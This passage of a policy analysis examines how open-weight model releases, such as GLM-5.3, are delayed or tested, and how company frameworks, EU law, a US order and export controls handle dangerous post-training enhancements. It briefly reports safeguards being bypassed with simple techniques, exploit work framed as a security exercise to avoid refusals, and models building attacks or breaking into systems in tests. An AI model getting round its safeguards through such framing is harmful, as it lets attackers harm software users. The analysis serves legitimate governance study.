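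Z.ai had promised to strengthen its safeguards, but Fasano and colleagues bypassed them between 64% and 100% of the time with simple techniques that failed against Anthropic's safeguarded models. Fasano and colleagues work for a competitor of Z.ai, but researchers at Epoch AI had a similar experience. In *AI can turn public security fixes into working exploits*, Ament, Edelman and Barry (2026) presented their work to GLM-5.3 as a security exercise and met no refusals from any provider, including Z.ai.

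Weak safeguards can still be worth having. Commey points out that a skilled attacker will remove them from an open model, while a casual one may give up. Suppose safeguards deter a share $\delta$ of the harm $m$ that casual attackers would do, but prevent a share $f$ of the useful work $d$ that defenders would do with the model. Leaving aside any effect on other benefits and on irreversible losses, they are worth adding if

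$$\delta m > f d$$

Commey's illustrative baseline sets $\delta$ at 0.62 and $f$ at 0.13. A bypass rate of 64% to 100% means that safeguards stopped between 0% and 36% of the attempts that used these simple techniques. If $m$ and $d$ are equal and everyone tries such a technique, stopping 36% is enough, but stopping 0% is useless. Some casual users won't try one, so the real share stopped is probably higher. Strengthening the safeguards may have helped a little, but it would not have been a good reason for a long delay.

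Giving defenders early access was potentially more useful, although by Commey's formula most of them would need more than 14 days to put protection in place. Z.ai's total of 2,400 flaws covers its GLM models in general, so it doesn't show what the security partners achieved with GLM-5.3 in those two weeks.

The most worrying later finding came at the end of October, when Ament and colleagues published attacks on Firefox that GLM-5.3 had worked out from security fixes users had not yet received. Similar attacks on Chrome failed. The researchers spent more than $100,000 on the Firefox work, including preparations and preliminary tests. They make no claim about whether open models help attackers more than defenders overall.

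This finding probably would not have changed Z.ai's decision if it had come in August. The company already knew that GLM-5.3 was good at building attacks from known flaws, and it published the weights anyway. Software makers would have gained more from learning it early. Ament and colleagues advise them to deliver updates faster and to keep fixes private until they are ready to ship, and a few months' notice would have given them time to start. Late warnings can still help, as when the researchers reported a previously unknown Firefox flaw to Mozilla, which fixed it in October.

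### What the comparison can support

| Model | Announcement to full weights | Knowledge before release | Likely effect on the release |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-2 | 264 days | OpenAI suspected misuse but had little evidence | Later and in stages |
| gpt-oss | Same day, after a postponement | Fine-tuned versions mostly scored below o3 | Wish for more tests delayed it; results supported the plan |
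| Kimi K3 | 11 days, as promised | Below the best closed models, above GLM-5.2; safeguards did not stop hacking | None visible |
| GLM-5.3 | About 14 days | Hacking ability grew faster than expected | Up to 12 extra days and early access for security partners |
| GLM-5.3-Flash | Same day | Z.ai knew what the larger model could do | None visible |

The length of the delay doesn't match the measured danger. OpenAI held back GPT-2 much longer than Z.ai held back GLM-5.3, although GLM-5.3 was vastly more capable. Competition may explain this. In 2019 few organisations could build a model like GPT-2, whereas in 2026 a developer that waited nine months would probably have been overtaken by other open models before it published. The companies also had different aims, and four releases are far too few to separate the effect of those aims from that of competition.

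The four releases also can't show how often early knowledge changes a release. Commey collected dates for five releases, including GPT-2, gpt-oss and Kimi K3, and warns that such a hand-picked set can't be used to estimate frequencies. The selection is especially misleading about cancellations, because a developer that finds a serious danger and quietly keeps the weights private may leave no public case to study. Even a random sample of four would be too small. If developers cancelled a quarter of the open releases they seriously considered, the chance of seeing no cancellations in such a sample would be $0.75^4$, or 32%.

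These cases also don't show whether the delays reduced harm. That would require knowing what attackers and defenders would have done if the same weights had come out earlier, and nobody kept the records needed to estimate it. Commey suggests recording four dates for every release: the announcement, the start of hosted access, the publication of the weights, and when each group of users could use the model in practice. For GLM-5.3, the first three are known at least roughly. Nobody has published the fourth for hospitals or criminals, although it is the date that matters most to them.

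## What company frameworks and governments do with early knowledge

Moonshot and Z.ai decided for themselves how to respond to what they knew about Kimi K3 and GLM-5.3. Some developers have published policies for making such decisions, and governments have begun to write rules. A rule helps with a post-training enhancement only if someone with the power to change a decision about the release learns of the technique before that decision is final.

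### What the companies promise

Twelve AI companies have published frontier safety frameworks, which are policies on how they will find and limit catastrophic risks from their models. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scored all twelve on 65 criteria adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Anthropic scored highest at 34%, Cohere lowest at 8%, and the median was 18%. A company that adopted the best practice of its peers on every criterion would score 54%.

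That ceiling is lowest, at 39%, for risk analysis and evaluation, which covers the thresholds at which a company must act. Stelling and colleagues argue that these thresholds need safety margins because dangerous capabilities can appear unexpectedly, and because better scaffolding can make old safeguards inadequate even if the model stays the same. But every company scored below 25% on defining how much risk it would accept. Many use words such as "severe" without a measurable condition, so an outsider can't tell how much margin is left. The scores cover only written promises, and a company may test more or less thoroughly than its framework requires.

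OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta all said in their 2025 frameworks that they would take scaffolding into account in their tests. OpenAI's framework was the most demanding. It called for the best scaffolds available at the time, a version of the model that rarely refuses, and fine-tuning if the company planned to publish the weights. Anthropic's covered the scaffolding, fine-tuning and expert prompting that a realistic attacker could use, and Meta's covered the tools and scaffolding already in circulation. Google DeepMind's specified only "appropriate" scaffolding, which left more to its testers' judgment.

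The frameworks were vaguer about techniques that nobody had invented yet. OpenAI treated any single round of testing as a lower bound on what people might later get from a model, but did not specify a margin. Google DeepMind set alert levels below its danger levels, so that a model should trigger an alert before reaching them. Anthropic's staff informally forecast how much further training and elicitation would add before the next full round of tests. The last two methods are designed to cover the interval between tests of a model that the company still controls. For an open release, the margin has to cover every technique that people will invent while the model is in use.

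Anthropic promised to retest fully once six months' worth of improvements in fine-tuning and elicitation had accumulated, using calendar time because it had no better measure of their effect. By comparison, Z.ai's gains between GLM-5.2 and GLM-5.3 took only 59 days. OpenAI said it would watch for new techniques and reassess as needed. In its first framework, from 2024, Google DeepMind aimed to test after every three months of progress in fine-tuning, but in later versions it says only that it will test regularly. Stelling and colleagues found that some companies had weakened their commitments without a clear justification. This makes it hard for outsiders to tell whether a company had a good reason for the change or was backing away from its commitment.

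At least two of the four companies have since replaced their frameworks. Anthropic's February 2026 version added regular public risk reports but dropped an earlier promise to stop training more capable models if its safeguards fell short. Meta now has an Advanced AI Scaling Framework. Tse and colleagues cite it as a case of a developer acknowledging that methods for monitoring open models after release are still underdeveloped.

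Someone at the company must also have the authority to act on a warning. Most of the twelve frameworks use phrases such as "may consider" for major steps like pausing development, and leave it unclear who makes the final decision. The median score for having a dedicated executive risk officer was zero. An engineer who discovers a week before release that a new harness doubles a model's hacking score may not know who can postpone the launch.

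Several companies also measure risk relative to their competitors, which Stelling and colleagues warn could weaken standards across the industry. For example, suppose each company accepts a model 10% more dangerous than the riskiest one available. After ten successive releases, the accepted danger would have risen by a factor of $1.1^{10}$, or about 2.6. A technique that improves every open model also raises the baseline for the next release.

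California's SB 53 gives these promises some legal force. The law requires large AI developers to publish their frameworks, and developers that break their own frameworks risk fines of up to $1 million per violation. According to Stelling and colleagues, what counts as a violation is still unclear. A promise to retest within a month of any major new technique is much easier to break than a promise to retest "as appropriate", so the law may discourage the specific commitments that would be most useful.

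### A framework for open models

The framework that Concordia AI and Z.ai published in November 2026 deals only with open release, which company policies mostly treat as a special case. Tse and colleagues go through each stage of risk management, identify the measures that stop working once the weights are public, and propose replacements. They limit the framework to open models near the frontier to avoid burdening the many smaller ones.

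To decide how much danger is too much, a developer weighs four factors: where people will use the model, who might misuse it, what a well-resourced group could get from it through fine-tuning, and how well society could withstand the harm. A model crosses the threshold when the first three together exceed what society can absorb. The developer then places it in one of three zones:

| Zone | Condition | What the developer does |
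| --- | --- | --- |
| Green | The remaining risk is broadly acceptable, even from versions that others have maliciously fine-tuned | Publishes the weights, with documentation and monitoring of feedback |
| Yellow | The risk is tolerable only with safeguards from the developer and hosting platforms | Releases in stages, gives access to vetted researchers, or offers hosted access while it evaluates a weight release |
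| Red | The model crosses a line for unacceptable harm, for example in hacking or biology | Suspends or postpones the release and evaluates the model again |

The framework advises retesting a model when methods, tools, training data, model design or the form of release change. That advice would clearly have applied to GLM-5.3. It's less clear what a developer should do when outsiders publish a better method for a model it has already released.

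Two parts of the framework would have conflicted over GLM-5.2. One concerns what a well-resourced group could do with the weights, which turned out to be a lot. The other sets the amount of testing by comparing the release with the best closed models, and recommends only simplified evaluation for models well below them. GLM-5.2 was far behind the leading models at hacking, so a developer following the second part might have tested it lightly. To avoid this, a developer would have to estimate what others could do with a model before deciding how thoroughly to test it.

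The factor for society's resilience has a similar weakness. Tse and colleagues write that the same model can be above or below the threshold depending on how well prepared the receiving society is. But a developer can't release open weights only to well-prepared countries, so a threshold based on a country with strong hospitals and fast software updates would be too lenient for many others.

If a developer concludes after release that a model belongs in the red zone, the framework provides for "ecosystem-level responses". Hosting platforms can check who is downloading or running the model, researchers can trace modified versions back to the original, and developers can share warnings and help each other respond to incidents. Tse and colleagues acknowledge that people can remove the marks that make a copy traceable, and that restrictions on the original often disappear when somebody uploads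 a modified version. The framework also does not settle who is responsible when someone modifies an open model to do harm.

The framework's measures are all voluntary, and it gives no numbers for its margins. Z.ai helped write it and benefits if governments accept self-regulation. Still, it gives a developer that has just learned of a dangerous technique several options that fall between cancelling a release and ignoring the problem.

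### What European law requires

The European Union's AI Act places extra duties on providers of general-purpose models that pose what it calls systemic risk. It presumes that a model poses this risk if training it took more than $10^{25}$ calculations, and publishing the weights doesn't exempt the provider. Stelling and colleagues explain that a provider can show it complies by signing the Act's Code of Practice and submitting a safety framework that meets the Code's criteria to the EU AI Office, which supervises these models.

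The Code's safety chapter, published in July 2025, is unusually specific about enhancements. Signatories must test models with state-of-the-art elicitation, which can include fine-tuning, scaffolding, tools and extra computation. Their testers must be at least as good at elicitation as the people likely to misuse the model. Signatories must also leave a safety margin for capabilities the testers missed and for improvements after the test. The Code doesn't set the size of that margin, so a signatory could comply with one far smaller than the gain from GLM-5.2 to GLM-5.3.

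The reporting deadline works better for hosted models than for open ones. A signatory must give the AI Office a report on the model by the time it puts the model on the European market, and an update if further post-training, new tools or more computation materially change what the model can do. If the report arrives on launch day, the office can still act on a hosted model, but it cannot act in time to stop people from downloading an open model's weights the same day. A provider must also notify the Commission within two weeks of learning that a model will meet the threshold for systemic risk, so officials may know months ahead that a model is coming without knowing what testers have found.

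These duties began to apply in August 2025. Under the Act's original timetable, the Commission could enforce them from August 2, 2026, and providers of models on the market before the duties began have until August 2027 to comply. The Commission can demand information, test a model, and order its provider to restrict, withdraw or recall it. Fines can reach 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. This is much more power than the AI Office would have under a voluntary agreement. But a recall order can't retrieve copies on private computers, and a fine is hard to collect from a company with no business in Europe.

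Someone who improves another company's model can also acquire duties. According to Tse and colleagues, this happens once the modification significantly changes the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. The Commission's guidelines use computation as a rough test, and treat the modifier as a new provider if

$$C_{\text{mod}} > \tfrac{1}{3}\,C_{\text{original}}$$

where $C_{\text{mod}}$ is the computation used for the modification and $C_{\text{original}}$ is the computation used to train the original model. Cursor's training of Composer 2, which took about three times as much computation as Moonshot's base model, would be far above this level. OpenAI's imagined attacker would not reach it. A third of the 2.1 million chip-hours behind gpt-oss is 700,000, while a million dollars bought about 500,000. A new harness takes no training at all. Many of the cheapest enhancements, which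 the most people can use, therefore create no new duty.

### The American arrangement

In May 2026, President Trump rejected a draft order that would have required a 90-day review before a model's release, The Next Web reports. *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026), the order he signed on June 2, is voluntary for developers. It requires agencies to create a classified test of models' hacking ability, and the director of the National Security Agency decides which models score high enough to count as "covered frontier models". Developers can then give the government access to such a model for up to 30 days before they release it to other trusted partners, and work with officials to choose those partners.

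The order therefore allows for a period in which defenders can prepare before attackers have the same capabilities. It also sets up a clearinghouse where government, AI companies and operators of critical infrastructure can coordinate to find software flaws and distribute patches, and it directs agencies to help rural hospitals, community banks and local utilities get defensive tools. If officials learned early of a technique that made models better at hacking, they could use these channels to prepare defenders without stopping a release. But the test covers only hacking, so the order creates no similar route for a technique that makes models more dangerous in biology.

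The text doesn't mention open weights, but the framework officials wrote to carry it out reportedly excludes them. Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reports that the version officials showed companies on August 4 covers only closed models, doesn't clearly define "state-of-the-art", and says that nothing in it restricts open models after release. Mitchell's *SCOOP* (2026) reports that officials told companies the same day that they were considering adding open models. PYMNTS's *White House AI Testing Shift Could Put Open Models in Risk File* (2026) relays a later WIRED report that the White House was preparing to include open models once they reached the frontier.

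The administration kept the framework secret, so it is hard to tell what happened next. In mid-October, *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026) still listed the models the framework covers as unknown.

If the exclusion still stands, a company can avoid a government review by publishing a model's weights, the one form of release it can't reverse. MacCarthy (2026), in *US Government's AI Risk Review Should Apply to Open Weight Models*, gives the example of Meta. Its closed model Muse Spark 1.1 broke into an outside company's systems during a security test, and Meta plans to publish the weights of the next version, Muse Spark 1.2. MacCarthy sees no reason why Muse Spark 1.2 should need less testing.

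MacCarthy rejects the common objection that testing an open model's safeguards is pointless because anyone can remove them. People can also strip safeguards from closed models through distillation or fine-tuning, MacCarthy argues, and that is no reason to leave them out. For enhancements, a better reply is that reviewers can run a worst-case test that doesn't rely on the safeguards, as OpenAI did with gpt-oss.

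The government may not be able to run such a test. It would need the weights, or at least hosted fine-tuning, along with a skilled training team and a lot of computing power. The order refers only to "access". Officials also reportedly encouraged companies to submit models as close to their final form as possible, which makes the results more accurate for the released model but leaves the developer little time to change the model's training. The Commerce Department signed testing agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI in May, according to Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026). All three companies are American, but the strongest open models come from China. Joseph Hoefer, a policy adviser, says in Axios' *What Trump's AI framework means for China* (2026) that the voluntary framework "was never going to be the right tool" for those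 models.

American companies are under pressure to cooperate with the arrangement. MacCarthy calls it "voluntary in name only" because a company that refuses risks export controls or some other intervention. The June order against Fable 5 and Mythos 5 had already shown how quickly the government could act. But the government has the most power over companies with hosted models and large businesses in the United States, and the least over a foreign developer about to publish weights.

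### What export controls can still reach

Export controls restrict the movement of goods, services, technology and information across borders (Cremean, 2026). They can apply to a model's weights until a company publishes them, which makes them available to everyone abroad. In January 2025 the Biden administration issued a rule controlling the export of advanced chips and some closed models' weights. *The open-weight paradox* notes that the rule exempted weights that a developer had already published. The Trump administration announced in May 2025 that it would rescind the rule.

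Khawam (2026), in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models*, argues that export controls can still work after a model's weights are public, but only at the right chokepoints. MacCarthy says an American ban could reach platforms such as Hugging Face, where people download weights, and cloud providers such as Amazon, Google and Microsoft, whose servers they use to run large models. MacCarthy concedes that some people would still get hold of a banned model, but says most businesses and ordinary users would avoid it.

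Governments could also limit access to chips. Kimi K3 needs so many that controls on buying or renting them could keep some foreign groups from running the model, and a larger number from training it further. Such controls would hinder an enhancement on the scale of Cursor's much more than Wei and colleagues' $16 fine-tuning, and they would not stop someone who can already run a model from using a new prompt or harness with it.

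A ban on downloads also has drawbacks. Just Security points out that export controls on open models would require developers to check who their users are, which would largely end open access. The controls would also do little about misuse inside the United States. American hosts would lose business to foreign ones. To address foreign hosting, MacCarthy proposes cooperating with China, starting with safety talks that the two governments had planned for September 2026.

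China's own rules may matter more than American export controls, because a Chinese regulator can act before Z.ai or Moonshot uploads a model. In a July 2026 speech, Xi Jinping called for encouraging open source and also for security and control. Some observers took this as a decision in favour of open release, but Webster (2026), in *Will China Crack Down on Open-Weight Models?*, concludes that the government has not yet decided how to balance the two. If a Chinese company discovered a dangerous technique, the government's response could therefore range from nothing to a ban on publishing the next model.

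### A technique found three weeks before a release

Suppose a university team discovers that a new training method makes open models far better at hacking, three weeks before a developer plans to publish a strong one. The rules would give different people a chance to respond:

| Rule | Who would probably learn of the method | What they could still change |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Company framework | The developer, if the team tells it or its own staff find the method | Everything about the release, at the company's discretion |
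| Concordia AI and Z.ai framework | The developer, and perhaps its security partners | The zone, and therefore the form and date of release |
| EU Code of Practice | The developer, then the AI Office through the model report | The developer could change the release; the office would probably hear too late to stop the upload |
| US voluntary framework | Federal officials, if the framework covers the model and the developer takes part | Early access for defenders, and informal pressure on the developer |
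| Export controls | Officials, if somebody tells them | The first upload if the developer is American, and later use of American hosts |

None of these rules requires the university team to tell anyone. They apply to companies that develop, modify, host or export models, but people outside those companies can also discover techniques. If the team only posts a paper, the company can still learn of the technique before this release, but only if someone there reads the paper in time and realises that it applies to the model.

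A developer that tests the method privately and delays releasing its model also has no duty to warn competitors, even though one of them may be about to publish similar weights. Companies could warn each other through the clearinghouse in the American order or the incident-sharing that Tse and colleagues recommend, but both are voluntary, and the clearinghouse covers software flaws, not ways of training AI.

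### The case against broader duties

A law could require developers to run worst-case tests, or to report any technique that greatly raises a dangerous capability. Opponents of stricter rules point first to the benefits of open models. Hospitals can run them without sending patient data elsewhere, and researchers can examine their internal workings. Communities can adapt them to languages that large companies neglect, and security teams can use them when hosted models refuse to help. The Business Software Alliance, a trade group, urged US lawmakers to preserve access to open models, partly because they lower the cost of AI (Dille, 2026, *Trade group urges lawmakers to preserve access to open-weight AI models*).

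Restrictions in one country may also just shift the supply to other countries. Most governments, universities and start-ups will never be able to build a frontier model, as Just Security notes in an article on American technological power, and curbs on American open models would push them towards Chinese ones. More than 230 technology companies and organisations, along with Nvidia, Microsoft and Meta, warned the US government against broad restrictions, Lawfare reports. Many of them have a commercial interest because they sell chips, cloud services or products built on open models, but that doesn't make the argument wrong. Truth on the Market's *Open Models, Closed Minds* (2026) adds that defensive AI tools spread more widely when people can choose between open and proprietary models.

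These benefits are a strong argument against a ban but a much weaker one against a test. If a developer delays a model by two weeks to measure what further training could do, users lose two weeks of access. The loss becomes serious if a regulator can extend the delay indefinitely, or if the test produces so many false alarms that developers cancel harmless releases.

Testing would also be a heavier financial burden for smaller developers. At $2 an hour, the chips that trained gpt-oss-120b would cost about $4.2 million to rent, so a worst-case test with a million-dollar computing budget would add about 24%. For a developer that spent $500,000 on training, the same test would triple the computing bill, and the developer could not afford to repeat it for every important new technique. Tse and colleagues avoid most of this problem by covering only models near the frontier. But exempting models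 based on size or their score at release would sometimes miss an important one, such as DeepSeek's V4-Flash. Government institutes could run the tests for smaller developers if they had the staff and computing power to do more than they did for Kimi K3.

In the United States, a rule that makes developers get permission before publishing a model's weights might also violate the First Amendment. Courts have not settled whether weights count as speech. In *A First Amendment Approach to Regulating AI Model Weights*, Vagle (2026) argues that any licensing system should include protections for speech however that question is resolved. A duty to report techniques confidentially would restrict publication less, but it would create a collection of dangerous methods that spies and criminals would want to steal.

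Smaller companies complain instead that they can't find out what the current American framework says. Officials discussed it with large developers in private, and critics quoted by Nolan (2026) warn that this may determine who gets a head start. The proposed FRONTIER Act would move oversight to a civilian agency, "where it can be seen and questioned", as co-sponsor Lori Trahan put it. An agency could publish the thresholds, deadlines and appeal procedures while keeping the enhancement techniques confidential. Small developers would then at least know, before uploading a model, what kind of discovery they have to report and to whom.
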